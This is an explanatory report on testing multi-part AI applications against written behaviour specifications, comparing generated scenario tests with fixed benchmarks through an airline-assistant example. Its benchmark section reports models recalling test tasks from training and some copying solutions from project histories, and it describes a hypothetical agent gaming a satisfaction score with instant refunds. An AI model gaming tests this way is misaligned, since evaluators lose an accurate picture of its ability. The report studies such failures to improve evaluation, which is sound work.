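# Testing compound AI systems against behaviour specifications

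## Compound AI systems and behaviour specifications

Behaviour-driven evaluation is a way of testing AI applications that consist of several parts. Testers describe what the application should do in a specific situation, such as when an airline passenger asks about a flight that crosses time zones. They generate questions or whole conversations from that description, run them through the application, and count the failures in each situation. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams have described programs in this form since the mid-2000s. Researchers more often test AI with a fixed benchmark, a set of questions or tasks written once and reused to score many systems.

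### The parts of a compound system

A compound AI system combines language models with retrievers, tools and documents to answer questions or take actions. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. In that post, Matei Zaharia and colleagues wrote that better AI performance increasingly came from such combinations and less from a language model on its own. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, likens the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it. The same fault can look quite different in a model and in a system. For example, a model on its own may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy.

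*Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) defines a compound AI system as S = (R, L, Tools, D, τ). R is a set of retrievers, which find relevant material, and L is a set of language models. Tools are functions that extend what the models can do, such as running code or searching the internet, and D is the collection of documents. τ is the topology, which is how the other components are connected. In practice, the topology is mostly ordinary code and settings. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists among these the prompt templates for each step, the rules that route a request to one model or another, and the parameters that govern how a model generates text. A developer can therefore change a system's behaviour by editing this code or these settings, without changing the model.

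The most common of these arrangements is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name for a trained model connected to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues describe today's usual procedure as having two phases. In the first, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It also turns the question into an embedding and picks the few chunks whose embeddings are nearest. In the second, the language model receives those chunks along with the question and writes the answer.

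### One request through an airline assistant

An airline assistant illustrates how the parts work together. *Build a Customer Support Bot*, a programming tutorial from LangChain, a company that makes software for such applications, explains how to build one. Bhagat and colleagues used the same architecture in their tests, with eleven databases, ten policy documents, a calculator and a tool that runs Python code. The tutorial's assistant can book and cancel trips, but the description that Bhagat and colleagues wrote for theirs limits it to looking up information.

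Suppose a passenger asks when flight DL0042 lands, in local time, and whether there is a baggage allowance for medical equipment. The wiring puts this message into a prompt with the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The language model can reply in words or call a tool, and here it needs a tool. A retriever turns the request into a database query and returns the flight's record, which shows departure at 06:59 and arrival at 07:54. Both times are recorded with an offset of four hours behind UTC, the international reference time. The destination is Hamburg, and another look-up returns its time zone, Europe/Berlin.

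So the stored arrival time differs from the local time at the airport. The model has to write a few lines of Python for the code tool, which converts 07:54 to 11:54 UTC and then to 12:54 in winter or 13:54 in summer. For the baggage question, the policy retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the sections of the airline's policy and returns the closest ones (two, in the tutorial's version). With all this in its prompt, the model writes a reply.

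The passenger can get a wrong answer even when every component here does its job. If the model passes 07:54 to the code tool and leaves out the offset, the Python runs without an error and returns the wrong time. Bhagat and colleagues recorded such faults on time-zone questions, where the assistant called the wrong tool or gave the code tool the wrong input. LangChain also warns in its tutorial that a language model can always ignore a policy rule it has looked up, and so tells developers to enforce the rules inside the tools.

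### Behaviour-driven development

Testers state the right behaviour in a form that is older than any of these systems. The programmer Dan North set it out in *Introducing BDD*, an article in the magazine Better Software in March 2006. He had been teaching test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it, and he kept finding that people did not know where to start, what to test, what to call their tests or how to understand a failure.

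To address this, he began by naming each test with a sentence containing "should" and replacing the word "test" with "behaviour". He liked "should" because it leaves room to ask whether the program really should do that. A test may fail because the program has a bug, because the behaviour has moved to another part of the program, or because nobody wants the behaviour any more. In the last case, the programmer deletes the test.

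Robert Martin wrote in *The Truth about BDD* (2008) that test-driven development states a module's requirements as unit tests, while behaviour-driven development states them as requirements. Bhagat and colleagues likewise contrast behaviour-driven development with testing code modules in isolation. That contrast fairly describes what the practice became, though North's early examples concern single classes of code. Late in 2004, he and the business analyst Chris Matts extended the practice to whole applications when they applied the new vocabulary to requirements and wanted one template that analysts, testers and programmers could all read.

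The template has a title, called the Scenario, and three clauses. Given sets out the context, When names an event, and Then states the outcome that should follow. In an example from Bhagat and colleagues, given that a user is on a website's login page, when she enters a valid name and password, then the site should take her to the homepage. North's cash machine example shows more clearly why the context needs its own clause. Two of his scenarios have the same event, a customer requesting cash, but different contexts. If the account is in credit, the machine should pay out, debit the account and return the card. If the account is overdrawn past its limit, the machine should show a rejection message, keep the cash and return the card.

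North also wanted these sentences to run as tests, and his tool JBehave tied each clause to a piece of program code. Writing that code is still the laborious part. *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that writes this code for ordinary software. The agents got 77 of 171 scenarios to run, compared with 22 for the strongest alternative.

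The Given, When and Then clauses have slightly different roles in tests of systems built on language models. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test customer-service agents that can change a company's records. The Given clause specifies what to put in the database and what the simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, should know. The When clause supplies that user's request, and the Then clause becomes a set of checks on what the agent writes and does. In one specification, a passenger who booked within the last 24 hours asks to cancel, and the agent may do so. In others, the request is the same but the passenger has no grounds for cancellation, so the agent must refuse. Quan and colleagues count a bug only if the Given conditions actually held and the agent's behaviour broke the Then clause.

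### A specification for the airline assistant

A test specification, then, is a written statement of a situation, what the user needs in it, and what the system should do. Bhagat and colleagues print one for the airline assistant without a Given line, with the context folded into When. In the full form it would read:

> Scenario: Flight times across time zones
>
> Given the passenger's flight departs in one time zone and arrives in another,
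>
> When the passenger asks for the flight's times,
>
> Then the assistant should identify the time difference, convert the times, and report both departure and arrival in the passenger's time zone.

Their software generated two questions from it. One asks for the scheduled departure and arrival times of flight DL0042. The other asks what time flight BA286 from San Francisco to London Heathrow lands. Both questions deliberately omit the words "time zone", because a passenger would not mention time zones and the assistant has to work out for itself that a conversion is necessary.

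Each question also shows how a test case, the concrete question, conversation or task that puts a specification into practice, can fail to match the specification. Someone in San Francisco who asks when BA286 lands almost certainly wants London time, as Bhagat and colleagues say in their comment on the question. But the Then clause, read literally, calls for the passenger's own time zone, which may well be California's, so a strict marker could fail the sensible answer. The problem with the DL0042 question is that the Given clause may not hold. In another of the published test conversations, the flight takes 55 minutes and ends in Hamburg, and most places that close to Hamburg keep the same time. The stored offset still makes a conversion necessary, so the question does test something, but perhaps not the situation in the title.

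### CheckList and its three types of test

Behavioural testing had reached language technology five years earlier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool for finding a language model's errors when its overall accuracy looks good. CheckList treats the model as a black box, so the tester examines inputs and outputs without needing to know the internals. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test.

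A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers that test one behaviour. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues filled a sentence template with different words to produce many remarks like "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment detection program should classify as negative. Google's commercial service failed on 76.4% of them.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not affect its sentiment, but it changed the Google service's prediction in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test, the tester changes the input and knows which way the output should or should not move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but the service failed tests with insults like this 34.6% of the time.

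Invariance and directional tests compare a system's answers with each other, so they do not need a reference answer, which is the answer stored with a test case as correct. Both are fairly easy to apply to the airline assistant. The arrival time it gives for BA286 should stay the same if the passenger's name changes, and should be one hour later if the passenger asks for it in a time zone one hour ahead.

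In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The models in that study are long out of date, but newer models still have some of the same faults. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that adding even a little irrelevant context changed the answers of every model tested.

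CheckList does not take into account what a particular system is for. The capabilities it tests are general linguistic ones that matter in most tasks. Users can add their own, but nothing in the grid points to the time-zone problem, which arises only because this assistant has a flight database and a code tool and serves travellers.

### The steps of the method

Bhagat and colleagues, who published their method for compound systems in November 2025, start from that purpose. They offer the method as a complement to existing benchmarks and a source of targeted test data that is otherwise hard to get without real users. Its scope is narrower than the name "compound AI" suggests. Chen and colleagues point out that it covers systems that answer questions in conversation from retrieved material, but not agents that rebook flights or issue refunds.

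The work begins with a description of the system's purpose, its capabilities and what is off limits. A language model uses this description to generate a large pool of candidate specifications, and a selection procedure keeps a small number that differ from one another and together draw on many documents. For each specification, the software retrieves matching documents, and a language model uses them to write test cases, which are conversations with a reference answer for every question. The testers run the system on the resulting test suite, and another step uses a language model, called the judge model, to mark each reply right or wrong. Each specification's failure rate is the share of its test cases that the system got wrong.

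## Why fixed benchmarks misjudge systems of several parts

A team that has built an airline assistant has easier ways to test it than writing specifications. It can look up published scores for the language model and the retriever, or run the whole assistant on somebody else's questions and report the percentage it gets right. Bhagat and colleagues argue that component scores leave out how the whole system behaves, that a single percentage doesn't show where the system is weak, and that the questions often follow the structure of documents instead of what people ask. Other researchers add that systems that behave quite differently can earn the same score, and that many benchmarks are out of date or contain errors.

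### Good components, wrong answers

Suppose the assistant has to retrieve the right record, call the right tool and write the right answer, and does each correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Each component's score can therefore look reassuring while more than one passenger in four gets a wrong answer.

Errors in real systems are not independent. A vague question can mislead both the retriever and the language model, and if the same tenth of the questions defeated every part, the system would still be right 90% of the time. If each part failed on a different tenth, the figure would be 70%. That range assumes that each component works as well inside the system as it did in its own test. Someone testing the language model alone may give it the correct passage, but in the assistant it gets whatever the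 retriever found. A model can also make up for a failed retrieval if it notices that it has the wrong record and searches again. The system can even fail when every component works, as in the time-zone fault.

Bhagat and colleagues found that failures rose with the number of documents used to build a question. Their celebrity trivia assistant failed on 52.3% of questions built from two documents, 56.0% with three and 59.3% with four. The share it got right fell by about 8% in relative terms with each extra document, roughly as if each one added an independent chance of failure. Their sports trivia assistant's failure rate rose less evenly, from 35.4% with two documents to 43.2% with three and 45.0% with four.

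Several groups have checked whether a good retrieval score predicts a good final answer, and the result depends heavily on how the system searches. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested 15 retrievers in four RAG pipelines. For each topic, they had a list of facts that a complete report should contain. They scored each retriever by how well its top documents covered those facts, and each finished report by the share of those facts it stated with a proper citation.

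One task asked for reports drawn from more than ten million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. In a pipeline that searched once and then wrote, the retrieval score predicted the report score well, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.88 depending on the metric. In a pipeline that searched, looked for gaps and searched again, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.29. With only 15 retrievers, correlations that low could easily be due to chance. Plain keyword search was the weakest retriever, scoring 0.35, while one combination of several retrievers scored 0.65. The repeated-search pipeline covered 49% of the facts with either, presumably because the language model kept writing new queries until it had found what was missing.

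Samuel and colleagues still recommend such retrieval scores as a substitute that takes fewer resources than testing the full system, partly because full-system results are noisy. But on another task, re-sorting the keyword results with a second model raised the retrieval score from 0.45 to 0.63, and while two pipelines then wrote slightly better answers, a third one's coverage dropped from 51% to 26%. A team using that third pipeline would want to know about such a drop, whatever the cause, but the retrieval score suggested an improvement.

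Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Less is More for RAG* that retrieval ranking and answer quality can move in opposite directions. They put 2,724 questions from one dataset to a language model with 7 billion parameters and compared seven ways of choosing and ordering passages from the same five candidates. The method with the lowest ranking score gave the best answers. However, it was a version of their own method, which discards passages, and discarding passages by itself lowers a score that gives credit for relevant ones. Among the five rival methods, better ranking almost always went with better answers when the model received only the top passage. When it received all five, their order made hardly any difference.

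*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) is more favourable to component scores. It found that several retrieval metrics correlated strongly with human ratings of the answers, one at nearly 0.7, though it calls it implausible that retrieval quality alone explains so strong a correlation. Overall, the evidence supports using retrieval scores for systems that search once, but gives little reason to rely on them for an assistant that decides what to look up next.

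Component tests are more useful after a system test has failed. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) points out that final-answer accuracy can obscure where a failure began. Singapore AISI gives the example of an application that leaks private data. Its developers need to know whether the leak happens during a tool call or in the final output before deciding whether to change the tool's safeguards, the output filter or the prompt.

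### What an average conceals

Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions that need a single look-up and 100 that need a chain of tool calls. An assistant that gets 95% of the look-up questions and 20% of the tool-chain questions right scores 87.5% overall. Despite this respectable score, a passenger with a complicated connection would find the assistant nearly useless. If 30% of real requests needed a chain of tool calls, the same assistant would be right only 72.5% of the time.

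The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Raising the score on look-up questions from 95% to 98% would add 2.7 points to the average, as much as raising the score on tool-chain questions from 20% to 47%. A team that wants a better average will probably choose whichever is easier.

Testers can break the results of a fixed benchmark down by category, as Singapore AISI advises. It also advises them to name some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to keep fixing and retesting until those failures stop. But a breakdown needs enough questions in every category. With 100 tool-chain questions, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If testers divide those questions among ten kinds of tool chain, the margin for each kind grows to about 25 points, which makes the figures of little use. A breakdown also can't reveal a weakness in time-zone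 conversion if the benchmark has no questions about it.

On the other hand, a team cannot tailor a fixed benchmark to its own system, because it did not choose the questions and cannot drop the ones the system gets wrong. A developer who writes the specifications, generates the test cases and picks the categories has many opportunities to make the product look better than it is, perhaps without meaning to.

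### Questions written from documents

For many question sets, a person or a language model reads a document and writes questions that the document answers. Bhagat and colleagues point out that these writers' aim is unrelated to the system under test. Someone reading an airline's baggage policy will tend to ask for the maximum weight of a checked bag, because the policy has a section on it. A passenger is more likely to ask whether she can take her father's oxygen machine on tomorrow's flight, and answering her may require the policy, the booking and the type of aircraft. The question about weight needs only one passage, so it hardly tests how the system's parts work together.

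Bhagat and colleagues plotted the situations implicit in QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, alongside their own specifications. The QuAC situations bunched together, while the specifications spread out. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had chosen specifications that were far apart.

The experiments by Samuel and colleagues give better evidence that the kind of question matters. On short questions, which one good document can often answer, the ordinary relevance of the retrieved documents correlated modestly with the quality of individual answers, at around 0.3. On long report requests there was almost no correlation, with values between −0.02 and 0.14. A team that chose its retriever by testing on short questions could therefore learn little about how well the retriever would work for the harder report requests.

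Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that static benchmarks have often failed to do so because they do not track performance in real use. They cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with it. These systems are hard to test partly because developers deliberately leave their uses open, so evaluators end up with vague targets such as "general intelligence". An airline assistant is easier to test because its developers can say what it is for.

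Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to compare test results with what happens after release and then revise the tests. For instance, if monitoring showed that an AI's code usually worked but that users often misunderstood it, the testers should start measuring whether the code is easy to read. For an earlier stage, Singapore AISI advises evaluators of a system that writes medical records to give it summaries of meetings between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. It also advises them to vary how users phrase things, since some people ask outright and others only hint at what they need.

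Many fixed benchmarks have the advantage of containing questions that people wrote, whereas a language model writes most of the questions in the behaviour-driven method. Although that method starts from a specification, the documents still influence the questions because the model writes its conversations from them. One of the published questions for the sports assistant is about "the team that Palmeiras defeated in the 1998 Copa do Brasil final", which sounds more like it was built by linking two Wikipedia pages than like something a football fan would say.

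### Same score, different conduct

A benchmark that checks only the result gives equal credit to systems that reached it in different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call this equifinality, a behavioural-science term for different processes that lead to the same end. In one of their examples, two customer-service agents are scored on whether the customer reports being satisfied within five minutes. One asks about the problem and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund. Both customers are satisfied, but the company with the second agent can expect more and more opportunistic complaints.

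The paper also gives a formal version of this argument. Let π stand for an agent's policy, meaning how it chooses its actions. Let M(π) be its score and φ(π) some property of its behaviour that matters, such as robustness. If two agents have M(πA) = M(πB) but φ(πA) ≠ φ(πB), then M does not identify φ, and no amount of testing with M alone will tell the agents apart. A behavioural test adds another measure, B, which is based on the agent's actions and differs whenever φ differs.

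For the airline assistant, B could come from the trace, the record of a run that includes its tool calls, retrieved text and intermediate steps. One assistant might look up flight DL0042 and convert the arrival time, while another repeats a time from its language model's training data. Both answers are correct until the airline changes its timetable. A tester can tell the two assistants apart before then by checking the trace for the look-up.

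The refund agents are hypothetical, and Cherep and colleagues describe their scenarios as stylised. The robot-control experiments they cite are firmer evidence. In one, researchers restricted a controller to switching its motors fully on or fully off. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although driving a real machine that way can damage it. In another, simple rhythmic controllers that ignored the robot's sensors scored competitively with learned ones. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse while the simple ones kept working, a difference that the benchmark scores had not shown.

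Cherep and colleagues argue that even a customer who got the right answer has reason to care how the system found it, because the process is often the best available information about what the system will do when conditions change. They consider competitive benchmarks effective where the score captures the property of interest, and do not want to replace them.

Checking the process can also produce false alarms. Singapore AISI says that comparing an agent's tool calls with an exact sequence makes sense when the workflow is fixed, but can mislead when the agent is more open-ended, because the agent may reach the right goal by another route. For open-ended agents, it prefers to check milestones, such as whether a file was correctly updated, whichever tool the agent used. A score based on outcomes doesn't penalise a sensible route that the tester didn't anticipate.

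In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) narrowed 4,767 records down to 262 papers on validating AI agents and classified each by its main concern. The largest group, 105 papers, was about behaviour, meaning whether an agent's whole course of action is competent, consistent and justifiable. Of those 105, 97 contributed their own benchmark or scoring procedure. Yet Mirto and colleagues also write that the prevailing benchmarks favour completed tasks and measure too little of the quality of the steps or the correct use of tools. They take that judgement from two earlier surveys, so their own count shows how much attention behaviour receives, but not how well researchers measure it. A single reviewer did all the screening, although a second independently classified the chosen papers and agreed on 226 of the 262.

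### Faulty and ageing benchmarks

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and the project's unit tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, 93 software developers helped check the tasks, with three on each task. Epoch AI nevertheless once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

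In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement may have been in tasks where a correct solution could be marked wrong.

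Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three. A sensible answer to the airline question about flight BA286 could fail in much the same way.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their official fixes from memory, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter required by the tests, which it remembered from the project's release notes.

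OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this set too. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, which is possible because some tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

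According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

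Agent benchmarks have comparable problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when the scorer records a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The unit tests in SWE-bench Verified show how outcome validity can fail.

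The example for task validity is τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. But an agent that does nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, so a scorer that checked only the final booking would credit it with understanding the rule, even if it had never read it.

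Scores also depend on the software around the model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its testing software, changing the tools, the test environment and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models on the same benchmark, they scored significantly higher. Rankings of language models therefore partly reflect the systems that testers have built around them.

Even so, a shared set of questions remains the simplest way to compare systems from different teams or years. Weidinger and colleagues credit benchmarks with giving AI researchers common directions. Singapore AISI considers public benchmarks useful in the early stages of testing, and it lists comparing results from tests tailored to one deployment as an unsolved problem. Replacing the questions makes it harder for models to rely on memory, but it interrupts the comparison over time. Mirto and colleagues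 cite two projects in which new tasks changed how the systems ranked.

Publication also made these audits easier, because anyone could read the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, run the tests and report faults. A private test suite generated for one airline's assistant may contain just as many faults, but outsiders would have no way to find them.

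## From a system description to test specifications

There are at least four ways to produce test specifications with a language model. They differ in what people write first, which may be a description of the system, a requirement, a decision tree or a list of the kinds of users and questions to expect. To compare the first three, suppose that an airline assistant tells passengers whether they can get their money back, and that the airline has this rule:

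> Passengers who cancel within 24 hours of booking receive a full refund. After that, only flexible tickets are refundable.

### Free generation

Bhagat and colleagues give a model the system description, a summary of the documents and a list of the tools. The model, GPT-4o in their experiments, writes one scenario in the Given, When and Then form. The software adds the scenario to a history, then prompts the model with that history to write a different one. They generated 300 scenarios this way, selected 30 and dropped those for which they had no suitable documents, which typically left 10 to 15.

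Their prompt contains fifteen rules for a good scenario. Some concern only wording, such as using the past tense for Given and "should" for Then. Others affect what the tests can find. The model must write placeholders such as "[actor]" instead of real names, so that one scenario can produce questions about many people or flights. Each scenario should test one thing, which makes a failure easier to interpret. The model should leave out scenarios that are too obvious. Each scenario's three clauses must fully reflect its title.

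Other parts of the prompt work against the rule about testing one thing. The prompt also requires each scenario to be "complex enough" because it will become a conversation of several turns. The sample scenario has two When clauses, one about an actor's first film and one comparing two actors' careers. Some of the published airline scenarios also combine tasks. For example, one about last-minute travel changes covers both the status of a flight and the location and price of hotels at the destination.

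For the refund rule, this method would probably produce a scenario like one that Bhagat and colleagues published about delayed flights. When a passenger asks about compensation or refunds, the assistant should check the policy and provide guidance if any is available. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify who gets a refund. At this stage the model has only a summary of the documents, which may omit the 24-hour limit. Once the history contains one refund scenario, the instruction not to repeat earlier scenarios may also discourage the model from writing another. The software retrieves the policy later, when it writes the conversations, so some questions may involve the limit, but this isn't guaranteed.

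The system description can be ambiguous too. The one for the airline assistant puts five things off limits, including handling refunds, but doesn't make clear whether the assistant may explain the refund policy. The delayed-flight scenario assumes that it may, but a stricter reader might expect the assistant to decline. None of the paper's seven generated airline scenarios requires the assistant to refuse a request, even though the model was given the list of limits. Bhagat and colleagues recommend that people refine and add to the generated scenarios. One of the three airline scenarios that people wrote for the study covers an invalid ticket number, for which the assistant should show an error message.

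Ten annotators marked each generated airline scenario as real or artificial and as relevant or irrelevant, and scored the whole set for diversity from 1 to 5. On average, they marked 84% of the scenarios as real and 65% as relevant, and gave the set 4.1 for diversity. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 15 in the main text but 10 in the appendix, so each percentage comes from either 150 or 100 judgements.

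The relevance score is the most worrying. Annotators were to mark a scenario as relevant if a person using an airline assistant would realistically have that need, and about a third of the time they marked it as not relevant. This is a weak result for a method meant to test what users are likely to ask. Bhagat and colleagues suggest considering human preferences when selecting scenarios in future.

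They also treat the diversity score as support for their selection procedure. But the annotators did not rate a random sample from the 300 scenarios or a set written by people, so we cannot know whether 4.1 is better than either would have scored. No one asked the annotators which important situations were missing, either.

### Permitted and forbidden behaviours

On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), a free, open-source testing tool. A developer first describes the required behaviour in ordinary language, along with the system and its tools. The example system on the project's website, *ASSERT*, is a travel planner. Its description lists six kinds of failure, such as inventing flight numbers and ignoring the user's budget.

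ASSERT first turns this description into a concept specification, a term used in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). A concept specification is a set of patterns, each describing one way a broad concept can appear in practice. Each pattern has a template with slots, the possible values of each slot, definitions of key terms, and the theories that justify including the pattern. For hateful rhetoric, one template is text that refers to a [TARGET_GROUP] and conveys a [HATE_EXPRESSION] toward it. Values for [HATE_EXPRESSION] include slurs, negative stereotypes and comparisons of people to animals or disease.

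Several AI agents produce the concept specification. One searches the literature and writes a report. Others play experts with different points of view and propose examples over several rounds, while a moderator combines their suggestions. Finally, one agent drafts the specification and another criticises it until they have a final version.

ASSERT converts the result into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers and policy experts can edit. It then generates harmless and adversarial test cases and varies them along dimensions the developer has declared. For the travel planner, these are the types of traveller and trip, so the tests might include an elderly couple on a luxury holiday and a business traveller with an emergency. Some cases are single questions, while others are situations a simulated user acts out over several turns.

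The website's example shows why the editing step matters. Its description of the travel planner forbids recommendations that stereotype travellers or destinations. The generated list on the same page has one permitted behaviour and five forbidden ones, none about stereotyping. The list may be only an illustration, but if a real list had this gap and nobody noticed, the tests might not cover stereotyping.

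A developer could give ASSERT the refund rule to test whether the assistant applies it correctly. The permitted behaviours would probably include confirming a refund for a passenger who booked this morning. The forbidden ones might include promising a refund on an old standard ticket, refusing one to a passenger who is entitled to it, and giving in when a passenger argues. If the developer declares three dimensions (the type of ticket, the time since booking, and whether the passenger accepts the first answer) with two values each, there are eight combinations to test.

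These tests would cover more than the rule, which doesn't mention passengers who argue. But they might not check the exact time limit. If the two values for time since booking are "recently" and "a while ago", the generated passengers may have booked two hours ago and two weeks ago, and an assistant that wrongly applied a 48-hour limit would then pass every test.

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports an internal study of how well the generated tests cover the intended behaviour. Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same written requirements. It ran the tests on three models and covered five behaviours: social scoring, flattery of the user, keeping to the task, proper use of tools, and unsafe health guidance.

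ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as the in-house method and found about 1.5 times as many cases of model behaviour worth inspecting. It separated stronger from weaker systems more than four times as well, and about half as many of its tests produced the same behaviour from every model. Microsoft attributes these gains to making the behaviour explicit before generating tests.

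Microsoft made the tool, chose the baseline and ran the comparison. The post gives ratios without the underlying numbers, so 1.2 times the coverage could mean an increase from 50% to 60% or from 80% to 96%. It also doesn't explain how Microsoft defined the full range of intended behaviour. Because the study tested models, it is only indirect evidence about assistants with several parts. Microsoft also asked subject experts to review 15 generated test sets, which the experts found generally well aligned with the intended policies.

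The evidence on the concept specifications is less favourable. Agarwal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, had one expert assess specifications for hateful rhetoric and another assess specifications for digital empathy, each for about 15 hours. Both experts gave the multi-agent method, the kind ASSERT follows, 1 out of 5 for clarity. For digital empathy, a specification from a single direct prompt scored 4 for clarity. Both experts gave the multi-agent method 4 for completeness after reading its research report and the summary of the simulated discussion.

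Specifications that Agarwal and colleagues adapted from published human work also scored only 1 and 2 for clarity, so the format itself may be hard to follow. These scores are only a rough guide, because there was one expert per concept and both experts were co-authors of the paper. But low clarity is a practical problem for ASSERT, which relies on people to check and correct the specification. The list of permitted and forbidden behaviours is at least simpler to read.

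### Tests from a decision tree

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a method for building and testing agents that requires much more detail at the start. People write a specification that includes the tools, the policies in order of priority, and a decision tree. Each branch of the tree has a condition, and each path ends in a leaf with a required action. One AI agent writes tests from the specification, and another revises the new agent's prompt until it passes.

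The refund rule has three leaves. A passenger who cancels within 24 hours gets a refund. After that, a passenger with a flexible ticket gets one and a passenger with a standard ticket does not. TestSmith, Rehan's name for the agent that writes the tests, produces one basic test for each leaf. It then rewords each basic test without changing its meaning, and writes pairs of tests that differ in only one condition. These correspond to the three types of test in CheckList. For the refund rule, they might look like this:

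| Type of test | Passenger's situation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Booked 10 hours ago, standard ticket | Full refund |
| Basic | Booked 3 days ago, flexible ticket | Full refund |
| Basic | Booked 3 days ago, standard ticket | No refund |
| Reworded | Same as above, but asks "Is my money gone?" | No refund |
| One condition changed | Standard ticket, booked 23 hours ago in one test and 25 in the other | Full refund in the first, no refund in the second |

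The last pair would catch the assistant with the 48-hour limit. TestSmith also prepares fixed replies for the agent's tools, so every run uses the same data. It hides invented details in these replies, such as a fake social security number, that should never appear in an answer. A customer-service specification with a 12-node tree typically produced 47 tests to use while building the agent and 45 that TDAD held back to check it afterwards.

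TestSmith may write a test only if it can cite the clause that requires the behaviour. This prevents a model from inventing a requirement and then failing the assistant for not meeting it. It also lets a developer who disagrees with a test go directly to the clause it cites.

However, a clause can be ambiguous. TDAD's additional tests include boundary cases, such as an order whose value is exactly at a refund threshold. In the airline's rule, "within 24 hours" leaves unclear what happens at exactly 24 hours. TestSmith could write one test that expects a refund at that moment and another that expects a refusal, and no assistant could pass both.

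Rehan gives a similar example in which a user asks for "top customers". One test might require the agent to ask what "top" means, while another requires it to answer immediately. To prevent this conflict, the specification can include examples of how to interpret unclear terms. Two of Rehan's 24 attempts to build an agent failed because TestSmith produced conflicting tests.

The refund rule also doesn't cover what happens if the airline cancels the flight. Since the tree has no such branch, TestSmith would not write a test for it, and such a test would break the rule about citing a clause anyway. Free generation has an advantage here, because a model might well use general information about air travel to produce a scenario with a cancelled flight. It would have no reliable answer to put in the Then clause, but the scenario would at least show the airline that its rule was incomplete.

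Rehan acknowledges other gaps. A requirement such as "be empathetic" is hard to turn into a precise test. TestSmith also avoids writing truly hostile or profane messages because of its model's safety training, so people still have to write the messages that test how an agent handles abuse. His four specifications had 10 to 14 nodes each, and he did not test the method on trees with 50 or more.

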